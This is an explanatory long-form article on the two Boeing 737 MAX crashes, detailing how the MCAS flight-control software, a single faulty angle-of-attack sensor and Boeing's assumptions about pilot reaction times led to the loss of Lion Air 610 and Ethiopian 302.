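# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and how the first was blamed on pilots

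## The aircraft, the two crashes and the bodies that investigated them

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered airline service in May 2017. Two of them crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit a field near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two flights died. On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the nose gave a false reading. Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response, while the pilots tried to bring it back up. Between the two crashes, the main protection against another crash was a checklist for pilots.

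### An old design with new engines

The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. Boeing had been leaning towards designing a new aircraft instead. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the change of plan to December 2010, when Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division, James Albaugh, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, and that a new small airplane towards the end of the decade was probably the right answer. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly telephoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was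 about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In August Boeing announced the re-engined 737. One industry analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design. By the time the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the aircraft in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders.

The 737 sits low to the ground, and the new engines were larger than the old ones, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. It also lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The new arrangement made the nose more likely to rise in some flight conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to counter this.

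Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. A pilot can take a short computer course between flights, but a simulator session requires hours in an expensive machine and takes the pilot off the roster for a day or more. An airline with a large 737 fleet would have to repeat this for every crew and weigh the cost against what it hoped to save on fuel.

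Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots shaped how it presented MCAS. The House Committee cites a June 2013 internal email about a plan to describe the software as part of an existing trim function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing gave up the goal only in January 2020, ten months after the second crash.

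### Terms from the flight deck

Angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. Increasing the angle produces more lift up to a point. Beyond that, the airflow breaks away from the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots call this a stall, which does not mean that the engines have stopped. The MAX measures the angle with two sensors, one on either side of the nose, each a small vane that swings with the airflow.

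The stick shaker warns pilots of an approaching stall by rattling the control column when the aircraft is flying close to its minimum speed. A false angle-of-attack reading can set it off when the aircraft is nowhere near a stall. On both accident flights, the captain's column began shaking around liftoff.

The stabilizer is the small horizontal wing at the tail. On the 737 the whole surface can tilt, and its setting is called the stabilizer trim. When the trim is set correctly, the nose stays roughly where the pilot put it after the pilot stops pushing or pulling on the column, but when the trim is badly nose-down, the pilot has to keep pulling hard to stay level. Pilots normally adjust the trim with switches on the control wheel, which drive an electric motor. The autopilot and MCAS can also drive that motor.

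If the stabilizer moves without being commanded, the crew should follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists the steps in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019): hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches to "cutout", and trim by hand. The switches cut electrical control of the stabilizer, which stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim, leaving them with a hand-turned wheel. If the crew uses the switches late, when the nose is already trimmed well down, the stabilizer stays in that position until they move it back with the wheel.

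### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, when a different Lion Air crew flew the aircraft that would crash the next morning. Its left sensor, which a mechanic had just replaced, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. When the captain saw the trim moving by itself, he set the cutout switches. He put them back to normal, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the trim out again. An extra pilot in the jump seat had recognised what was happening and gave the crew instructions. They flew on to Jakarta with manual trim and landed safely.

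The next crew took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the following morning with the same 20-degree disagreement. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed and reported a "flight control problem". Over the last six minutes, the automatic trim pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each time with electric trim, fully at first and then only in part, and never used the cutout switches. The flight data recorder stopped about twelve minutes after takeoff. All 181 passengers and eight crew died, and an Indonesian diver later died in the recovery work.

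Shortly after liftoff on the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. This crew did use the cutout switches, as Boeing and the FAA had advised by then. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, the automatic trim pushed the nose down again. The flight had lasted six minutes, and all 149 passengers and eight crew died.

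The NTSB noted that the three crews responded in three different ways, which left room for disagreement from the start. The safe landing of 28 October could be evidence that a competent crew could handle the fault, or a warning that the fault had nearly brought down an aircraft the day before the first crash.

### Who investigates and who decides

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT, or NTSC in English), therefore led the Lion Air investigation, and Ethiopia's Accident Investigation Bureau led the one into the Ethiopian crash. The country that designed and built the aircraft has a right to take part, so the US NTSB sent investigators to both sites, with technical advisers from Boeing, the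 FAA and the engine maker General Electric. Other countries may also help. Australia's safety bureau, the ATSB, supplied specialists to read the Lion Air flight recorders, according to its *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019).

None of these investigators can ground an aircraft. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that his agency does not set operating standards or certify equipment. The NTSB makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to act on them. The FAA certifies American designs. It can also ban a type from flying or issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Foreign regulators make these decisions for their own airspace and airlines.

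After the Lion Air crash, Indonesia controlled the public release of information from the investigation, so outsiders learned little until KNKT chose to publish. Boeing and the FAA did not have to wait, because Annex 13 gives participating countries early access to the data so that they can deal with safety problems during the inquiry. Sumwalt credited that access with letting the FAA and Boeing address deficiencies promptly.

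The investigators also divided the work by expertise. According to *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff memo for a May 2019 hearing, Indonesia and Ethiopia were to examine pilot experience, training, operations and maintenance, while the NTSB and FAA served as the technical experts on design and certification. The arrangement is sensible, since Americans had designed and certified the aircraft. But it also meant that Boeing and the FAA, which had approved the design, held much of the knowledge needed to find fault with it.

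### Preliminary facts, final causes and legal blame

Investigators normally publish two reports. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, IATA, calls for a preliminary report of factual information within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. KNKT met both deadlines for Lion Air. Its preliminary report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), came out in late November, before divers had found the cockpit voice recorder. By design, it contained no analysis or conclusions. The final report came out on 25 October 2019.

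In November 2018, KNKT addressed its recommendations to only one organisation, Lion Air. In its final report, it addressed recommendations to seven, including Boeing and the FAA. The early list was not a finding against the airline, because KNKT had not yet done its analysis, but it could have led readers to blame Lion Air because it named no one else.

Finding causes is also separate from assigning legal blame, which is the courts' job. KNKT printed a notice at the front of its report about its information and recommendations: "In no case is it intended to imply blame or liability." Investigators look for contributing factors, meaning actions, omissions, events or conditions without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT's final list had nine. The definition does not rank these factors. A missing maintenance log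 entry and dangerous software can both qualify, so someone who picks out either one can truthfully say that the investigators named it. Deciding which cause most deserves blame or correction (attribution) takes further judgement.

The House Committee's September 2020 report strongly faults Boeing and the FAA. Democratic majority staff wrote it after 18 months of work, drawing on some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It is the fullest account of the months between the crashes, but the documents and dates it cites deserve more weight than its strong language.

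### Timeline, March 2017 to March 2019

Most of the dates below come from that report. The fleet counts come from the FAA. *US Issues Emergency Order On 250 Boeing 737 Max* (Sumaira FH, 2018) quotes the first from a press release, and the second appears in the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the 737-8, the first MAX model. |
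| May 2017 | Malindo Air of Malaysia carries the first paying passengers. |
| 28 October 2018 | A Lion Air crew meets the sensor fault and lands safely in Jakarta. |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in the same aircraft, killing 189. |
| Early November 2018 | A diver dies during the recovery work. |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin on false angle-of-attack readings. |
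| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency airworthiness directive. The fleet numbers 246, with 45 in the US. |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS by name in a message to airlines. |
| 27 November 2018 | KNKT publishes its preliminary report. |
| December 2018 | The FAA estimates the risk of further crashes if MCAS stays unchanged. |
| 9 January 2019 | The FAA begins an internal review of how it certified MCAS. |
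| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 and bringing the toll on board to 346. |
| 11 March 2019 | The FAA tells foreign regulators to expect design changes. The fleet numbers 387, with 74 in the US. |
| 12 March 2019 | The European Union's regulator suspends MAX flights. |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the aircraft in the US. |

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

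### The puzzle

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018). Based on Boeing's analysis, it warned that a falsely high reading from a single sensor could produce repeated nose-down trim commands, serious difficulty in controlling the aircraft, and "possible impact with terrain". The directive did not name MCAS, but it described the sequence that would destroy a second aircraft. The MAX nevertheless kept flying for another four months, and the fleet grew by more than half between the two crashes.

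Boeing and the FAA already suspected the MCAS software before the Ethiopian crash and were working on a redesign. The day after the crash, the FAA still expected to make the changes mandatory by April 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2019). To limit the risk until the redesign was ready, they relied on an interim mitigation, which was to remind pilots of the runaway stabilizer procedure. Whether that was reasonable depended on how quickly MCAS could make an aircraft unrecoverable, and on what a crew could be expected to notice and do in that time.

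## How MCAS turned one false reading into a dive

How quickly MCAS could make a 737 MAX unrecoverable depended on how far it moved the stabilizer each time, how often it moved it, and how much of that movement the pilots reversed. Boeing's design fixed the size and timing of the movements, but the pilots' corrections varied. On Lion Air flight 610, the corrections became much too short in the last minute, after the captain handed the controls to the first officer.

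### What the larger engines changed

The casing around a jet engine produces lift when the air meets it at a steep angle. On the MAX, with its larger engines further forward, this lift pushes the nose up. A pilot already raising the nose then needs less force to raise it further.

When the FAA (2020) cleared the aircraft to fly again, it published a review that located the problem in small areas of flight that airliners do not normally enter, such as the approach to a stall and hard manoeuvres. The FAA's rules still apply there, and they require a heavier pull on the column than the MAX would have needed without MCAS. KNKT notes that one aim of these rules is to prevent the column from being so light that a pilot over-controls the aircraft.

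Boeing chose to meet the rules with software. It added MCAS to the 737's existing speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer automatically to help hold a steady speed while a pilot is flying by hand. As the angle of attack rises, MCAS trims the nose down, so a pilot who wants to keep the nose where it is has to pull harder on the column.

Pulling back on a 737's control column normally cuts off any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back therefore did not stop a false activation.

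Albright (2019), a business-jet pilot and former Air Force safety officer, instead attributes the rising nose to the engines' thrust, which acts further forward than before. High power can raise the nose, but the FAA's explanation better fits the inputs to MCAS that KNKT lists. They do not include thrust, only the angle of attack, the flap position, the rate at which the nose is rising or falling, two measures of speed, and whether the aircraft is in the air.

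### The dispute over "anti-stall"

Journalists often described MCAS as protection against stalls. Fortune (2018) reported that it lowers the nose "to prevent stalls", and DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* called it an "automatic anti-stall safety system". The FAA instead describes it as a way to give the control column the required feel. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), by a panel that had no part in the original certification, likewise describes it as improving the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack.

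The journalists had some reason to use the label. MCAS works close to a stall, and Boeing made it more powerful in 2016 to improve how the aircraft behaves in a stall and help pilots identify one more clearly. But the FAA later reported that, in tests, the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules both with and without MCAS. It also said that the MAX would not meet FAA requirements without MCAS. Both statements can be true if, as the FAA said, the shortfall was in the force on the control column.

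Critics also disagree with the FAA about how serious the underlying problem was. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure titled part of its chapter on MCAS "New Larger Engines Resulted in Aerodynamic Instability in Critical Situations", and Albright suspects that the MAX was the first inherently unstable 737. A control column that becomes too light means the aircraft resists a rising nose less than it should. This is a loss of stability, but a much less severe one than in an aircraft that cannot fly without a computer.

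The label makes MCAS sound like something the pilots needed, but they did not need it in an ordinary climb. It also hides how poorly MCAS compares with the devices that many aircraft use to push the nose down when the wing stalls. According to Albright, most of these devices use two angle-of-attack sensors. If the sensors disagree, the device stops pushing and alerts the pilots. MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly based on readings from one sensor.

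### One activation, step by step

The MAX has two flight control computers, and control alternates between them each flight, starting with the left one after the aircraft is powered up. Only the computer in control runs MCAS. Before the grounding, MCAS used only the angle-of-attack sensor on that computer's side, so a working sensor on the right made no difference when the left computer was in control.

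KNKT describes the sequence in the original software, which ran as follows:

1. MCAS could act only in the air, with the autopilot off and the flaps up. (Flaps are panels that extend from the wings to give extra lift at takeoff and landing.) The angle-of-attack reading also had to exceed a threshold, which varied with the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.
2. MCAS then trimmed the nose down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. The largest movement took about ten seconds.
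3. Once the reading fell below a second threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its earlier position. With a sensor stuck some 20 degrees too high, this did not happen.
4. A pilot could interrupt MCAS at any time by pressing the electric trim switch, and could use the same switch to bring the nose back up.
5. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

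The restart was based on the assumption that pilots would hold the switch until they trimmed the aircraft fully back to neutral. The software did not check whether they had. According to the FAA, a press of any length reset MCAS, and the next command moved the stabilizer by a further increment regardless of its current position. Boeing had limited the size of each movement but not the total.

MCAS also trimmed faster than the pilots could. The 737's electric trim runs at a high speed with the flaps extended and a low speed with the flaps up. MCAS operated only with the flaps up, when the pilots' switches were limited to the low speed, but it used the high speed. On Lion Air flight 610, one activation removed about 1.5 degrees of trim in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds on the switch to restore 1.6 degrees.

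### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in 2012, one activation could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, falling to 0.65 degrees at high ones. Boeing intended the change for a slow aircraft approaching a stall in level flight, when the stabilizer has to move further because control surfaces have less effect at low speed.

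A jet that has just taken off has a low Mach number, even at 250 knots, so a false reading then would trigger MCAS in the range where it could move the stabilizer furthest. The first activation on flight 610 came at about that speed and moved the stabilizer by 2.3 degrees.

Pilots read the stabilizer's position on a scale marked in units, each equal to one degree. Zero is as far nose-down as the stabilizer will go. The Lion Air crew had it at 6.6 units before takeoff, and it stood at 5.4 when the first officer took over near the end of the flight. From there, if the pilots made no correction, the stabilizer would reach zero on the ninth movement of 0.6 degrees, or on the third movement of 2.5 degrees.

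### How partial corrections add up

Suppose an aircraft is flying level with its trim at 5.5 units. MCAS runs for eight seconds, the pilot trims nose-up for three seconds and lets go, and five seconds later MCAS starts again. In the Lion Air data, MCAS moved the stabilizer by roughly 0.25 units per second, and the captain's switch moved it by roughly 0.2. In each cycle, MCAS therefore moves the trim 8 × 0.25 = 2.0 units nose-down, and the pilot restores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 units. The trim ends each cycle 1.4 units further nose-down than it began.

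| Cycle | Trim at the start | After MCAS | After the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Three cycles take 48 seconds, and the fourth activation would move the stabilizer to its stop. The pilot would have to hold the switch for ten seconds to undo each activation. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, the same three-second correction would have undone each one completely.

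The pilot can also pull back on the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. But as the stabilizer tilts further, the elevators have to counter a stronger nose-down force and the column becomes harder to pull, until eventually the elevators cannot hold the nose up.

Investigators tested repeated MCAS activations in Boeing's engineering simulator on 3–6 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. The team included people from KNKT, the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing and Lion Air. When crews trimmed only in short bursts, as on the accident flight, the nose-down trim built up until they could not hold altitude by pulling back on the column. After two full activations with no correction, one participant described the column as "too heavy". In another session, the crew kept countering MCAS with the trim switches. The aircraft remained controllable, and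 the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem.

The sessions partly supported the view that a crew could manage the fault. But the organisers had told the crew in the sessions which checklists to complete, including the runaway stabilizer checklist, while the Lion Air pilots had to work out for themselves which one applied. People from Boeing and the FAA also saw in the sessions, three months before the second crash, what happened when a crew corrected too little.

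### The last flight of Lion Air 610

KNKT reconstructed the flight from the data and voice recorders. All times here are local.

The two sensors already disagreed as the aircraft gathered speed on the runway. The pilots had no direct sign of this, because the alert for it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The fault did affect other instruments, including the flight director on each pilot's screen, which shows where the nose should point. At 6:20:16 the captain's indicated one degree down and the first officer's indicated 13 degrees up.

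The captain's stick shaker started at 6:20:35 and ran for most of the flight. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, so those readings also differed between the two pilots' displays. At 6:20:44 the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's showed 173. Half a minute later they showed 340 feet and 570 feet. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport, and the captain did not reply.

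At 6:21:28 the first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude. The controller answered 900 feet, but the radar screen almost certainly showed a figure sent by the aircraft, so the answer was not an independent check.

MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. The crew began retracting them at 6:22:04, and they were fully up at 6:22:33. Automatic trim then pushed the nose down for about ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The aircraft lost about 600 feet, at one point descending at more than 3,500 feet per minute. The captain called for the flaps to come out again and trimmed the nose up.

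Extending the flaps shut MCAS off for more than two and a half minutes, although other automatic trim movements continued. Nothing on the voice recording indicates that either pilot linked the flaps to this change. They also had conflicting speed information to interpret. At 6:23:00 a recorded voice warned of low airspeed while both displays showed more than 300 knots. Eight seconds later, the band marking "too slow" on the captain's speed scale met the band marking "too fast", so no speed appeared safe. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding.

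The flaps began to retract again at 6:24:52, without any recorded discussion. They were fully up at 6:25:27, and MCAS activated in the same second. The first officer had started reading the checklist ten seconds earlier.

That checklist could not have led them to the cause. One step was to compare their speed readings once the aircraft was in trim and stable, which MCAS kept preventing. The checklist also treated a reading as unreliable only if it was more than 20 knots from a reference figure, and the captain's and first officer's readings were about 15 knots apart.

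Over the next five minutes and twenty seconds, MCAS activated 21 times, about once every 15 seconds. The captain repeatedly interrupted it and trimmed the nose back up, often for six or seven seconds. At 6:26:06, for example, he interrupted an activation and trimmed for six seconds. MCAS started again at 6:26:17, five seconds after he let go. His corrections mostly brought the trim back above 5 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet but never held a steady altitude.

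Meanwhile the first officer was working through the checklist and answering the controller, who kept giving the crew new headings. At 6:28:18 the captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an engineer travelling on the flight.

Albright argues that the pilots should have turned the trim system off during this period, since they should have realized from having to trim nose-up again and again that the nose-down inputs were not their own. The cutout switches would have stopped MCAS, as they had the previous evening. But the captain's corrections were enough to keep the aircraft in the air. They also kept resetting MCAS, so the trouble came back in short episodes that he could deal with one at a time.

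At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control but did not mention how much nose-up trim he had been using. The first officer trimmed up for three seconds and confirmed at 6:30:54 that he had control. The trim stood at 5.4 units, and his altimeter read 5,900 feet. The captain then radioed the controller to ask for a change of route to avoid weather.

Five more activations followed. The table covers the first four.

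| MCAS starts | Duration | Lowest trim recorded | First officer's nose-up trim | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

In these four cycles, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for ten. He was also pulling back on his control column, with a force that peaked at 103 pounds according to KNKT. In tests of whether an aircraft is safely controllable, certification rules allow a pull of at most 75 pounds, for a short time and with both hands.

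At 6:31:33, with the aircraft descending at about 1,900 feet per minute, the first officer told the captain that it was flying down. The captain was answering a controller's question about altitude. Three seconds later the first officer repeated the warning, and the captain told him it was OK. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, with about 3,500 feet left. An automatic voice called "terrain, terrain" at 6:31:51. MCAS activated for the last time at 6:31:53. The data recorder stopped a second later, one minute after the first officer had confirmed that he had control.

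In an early account in November 2018, Fortune reported that the pilots did not seem to be countering the nose-down movement in roughly the final 30 seconds. The full data show that the first officer was countering it, pulling with nearly all the force he could be expected to apply and trimming in two-second bursts. He would have needed about ten seconds of trimming to undo each eight-second MCAS activation.

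## The assumption that pilots would catch the fault

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would stop MCAS if it activated by mistake. It therefore rated the fault as one that an airliner could tolerate fairly often, and it let MCAS rely on a single sensor, with the pilots as the backup instead of a second sensor. The same assumption meant that any crash caused by a false reading could be described as the crew's failure, because they had not done what Boeing expected of them, however unrealistic that expectation was.

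### Hazard classes and the rates they permit

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer assesses how each system could fail and how bad each failure would be. This functional hazard assessment classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the class, the rarer the manufacturer has to make the failure.

The table gives the usual limits for airliners in the three upper classes. The last column illustrates these limits for a hypothetical fleet of 250 aircraft (about the size of the MAX fleet at the time of the first crash), each flying eight hours a day.

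| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest rate per flight hour | At that rate, one failure in the fleet every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 50 days |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with a crew that may not cope and possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million | 14 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 1,400 years |

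Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, according to the NTSB. The false readings that led to the two crashes came less than five months apart, roughly within the limit for a major failure. The limit for a "hazardous" failure would have allowed about one every 14 years in a fleet of that size.

A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes FAA guidance that no single component failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. That guidance covers small aircraft, but the same principle applies to airliners.

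The committee cites a CNN finding that the FAA had received at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Bloomberg found at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment had damaged a sensor on a US aircraft. These counts do not give a failure rate without the number of hours flown, but they show that Boeing had to plan for a bad sensor as an ordinary event.

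### Four seconds

The rating depended on how soon the pilots would act. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would deal with a runaway stabilizer within four seconds, usually counted as one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer about one degree in four seconds and could complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees in ten. A pilot who acted within the assumed time would therefore face a heavier column and some extra work, which fits the description of a major failure.

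Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing made the same assumptions for MCAS that it made for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. When it made MCAS more powerful in March 2016, it had pilots try the fault again in a simulator and concluded that the rating did not need to change.

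The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that examined the MAX's certification, found no studies to support the figures in the FAA's guidance for how quickly pilots recognise a malfunction and respond. It also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

The flight recorders show that on all three flights with the sensor fault, the first MCAS activation ran for nine or ten seconds, so none of the crews stopped it within four seconds. All three aircraft survived that activation, so a slow first response was not enough to cause a crash. Both crashes came after MCAS had activated again, and Boeing had assessed repeated activations separately.

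### The simulator session of 2012

Boeing had evidence against the four-second figure from early in the programme. In an email of 1 November 2012, obtained by the House Committee, a Boeing engineer wrote to two test pilots about recent simulator trials. The pilots had faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, a steep, tightening turn used to test handling at high angles of attack. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic".

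The engineer asked the pilots whether crews who had been trained in MCAS, or at least knew about it, would respond quickly enough to justify rating the fault as hazardous, or whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the problem in time.

Boeing rated the fault "hazardous" in a wind-up turn but kept the lower rating of "major" for normal flight. Airliners hardly ever make such turns, so the hazardous case would arise only if a sensor failed during one.

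Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing issued six versions of an internal document on the requirements for MCAS. Each listed four seconds as a typical reaction time and recorded that a reaction of more than ten seconds had been catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. At least four authorised representatives, Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA, wrote, reviewed, approved or received these documents. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, though no specific rule required it to do so. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee's staff that they had not known about the ten-second result.

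The session is weaker evidence about the crashes than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because the email gives only two pilots' results and they were flying a demanding test manoeuvre, not climbing away from an airport. It is good evidence about reaction times, though, because these were professional test pilots taking part in an assessment of this hazard, and one still took more than twice as long to react as the guidance assumed.

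### The emails of 2015 and 2016

Boeing's engineers also asked about the faults that later combined in the crashes. In December 2015 one of them, who was also an authorised representative, asked whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation" or whether the software did any checking. Boeing left MCAS relying on one sensor and did not add a comparison with the other.

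Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards, for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, with limited power. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column. A military tanker and an airliner have different requirements, but the tanker version shows that Boeing knew how to design MCAS without relying so heavily on the crew.

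The question of repeated activation came up after a test flight on 13 June 2016. During a low-speed manoeuvre, MCAS kept undoing the pilot's trim inputs. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor noticed that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended a formal problem report, which one of the test pilots filed.

Over the next nine days, Boeing staff dealt with three questions about MCAS. The House Committee does not name the engineers involved.

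| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | An engineer asked what would happen with a faulty angle of attack or Mach number. | Another engineer replied: "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately." |
| 16 June | A second engineer asked whether the trim problem was a matter of safety or of certification. | On 20 June a colleague replied that it was about certification, except that a pilot who kept struggling against MCAS could end up "in a large mistrim". |
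| 22 June | A review meeting discussed a sensor that failed with a high reading. | The meeting decided that other systems would react to the failure too, that "MCAS is small in comparison", and that Boeing did not need to redesign it. |

The first answer was wrong for the kind of fault that caused the crashes. It may have been right for a sensor whose signal the computer could detect as invalid, but on the accident flights the computer treated the false angle as valid, and MCAS kept running.

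The second answer described how Lion Air flight 610 would later crash. The engineer who wrote it saw that the trim could build up if a pilot kept struggling with MCAS, but treated this as an exception to the general view that safety was not at risk.

Those at the meeting on 22 June did agree to one change. Boeing would raise the angle of attack at which MCAS started, so that it interfered less in the manoeuvre from the test flight. The minutes called this an "easy fix" that needed no further flight tests, but the change did not address the problem of a sensor stuck at a high reading.

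Boeing later defended the decision to the committee, writing that its technical experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and had concluded from their collective experience that a crew could manage with well-understood techniques. In December 2018 it told the FAA that its staff had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing acknowledged in the same presentation that this reasoning was in an email about the June 2016 meeting and not in the formal certification documents.

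Boeing considered the fault and rejected a redesign because it trusted the crew to catch it. But Teal approved the design of MCAS without knowing that it used only one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### What the simulator tests left out

At the June 2016 meeting, engineers had counted the stick shaker among the systems that would react to a bad sensor, and they saw this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. On the accident flights, the stick shaker helped make the MCAS problem harder to see.

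Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when a sensor failure triggered MCAS. According to the NTSB's September 2019 report, Boeing made the stabilizer in the simulator move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the sensor failure itself. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. They did not get the stick shaker or the warnings that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to measure the response to an MCAS activation whatever the cause. That made the test more general, but it also removed the distractions that any crew with a false sensor reading would face.

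The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It cited research showing that competing alerts can overwhelm people and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. In announcing the report, chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the two crews had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its criticism of the tests does not clear the crews of every mistake.

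The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They come down to four changes:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX with all the alerts that a fault could set off, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed.
- Makers of other US airliners should do the same, and the FAA should encourage foreign regulators to consider it.
- The FAA should develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then write them into its rules and guidance.
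- The FAA should set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require airliners to have them.

The FAA welcomed the recommendations and promised to review them, according to Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts*.

At a congressional hearing in December 2019, John Cox, a former airline pilot and an accident investigator for 33 years, described what the simulator tests had missed (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). He said that about seven failures appear at once as the aircraft leaves the ground, and called the result "pandemonium". He had once had a stick shaker go off with passengers on board, and had found that alone challenging enough.

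Some people argued that American or European pilots would have coped with the fault. Cox knew of informal simulator trials in which such pilots also let the aircraft reach a very high speed. Cox called these trials anecdotal, so they cannot show how often crews would fail, but they count against the idea that only pilots from poorer countries would struggle. Cox still listed pilot performance and dependence on automation among the factors in the Lion Air crash, alongside design, maintenance and regulation.

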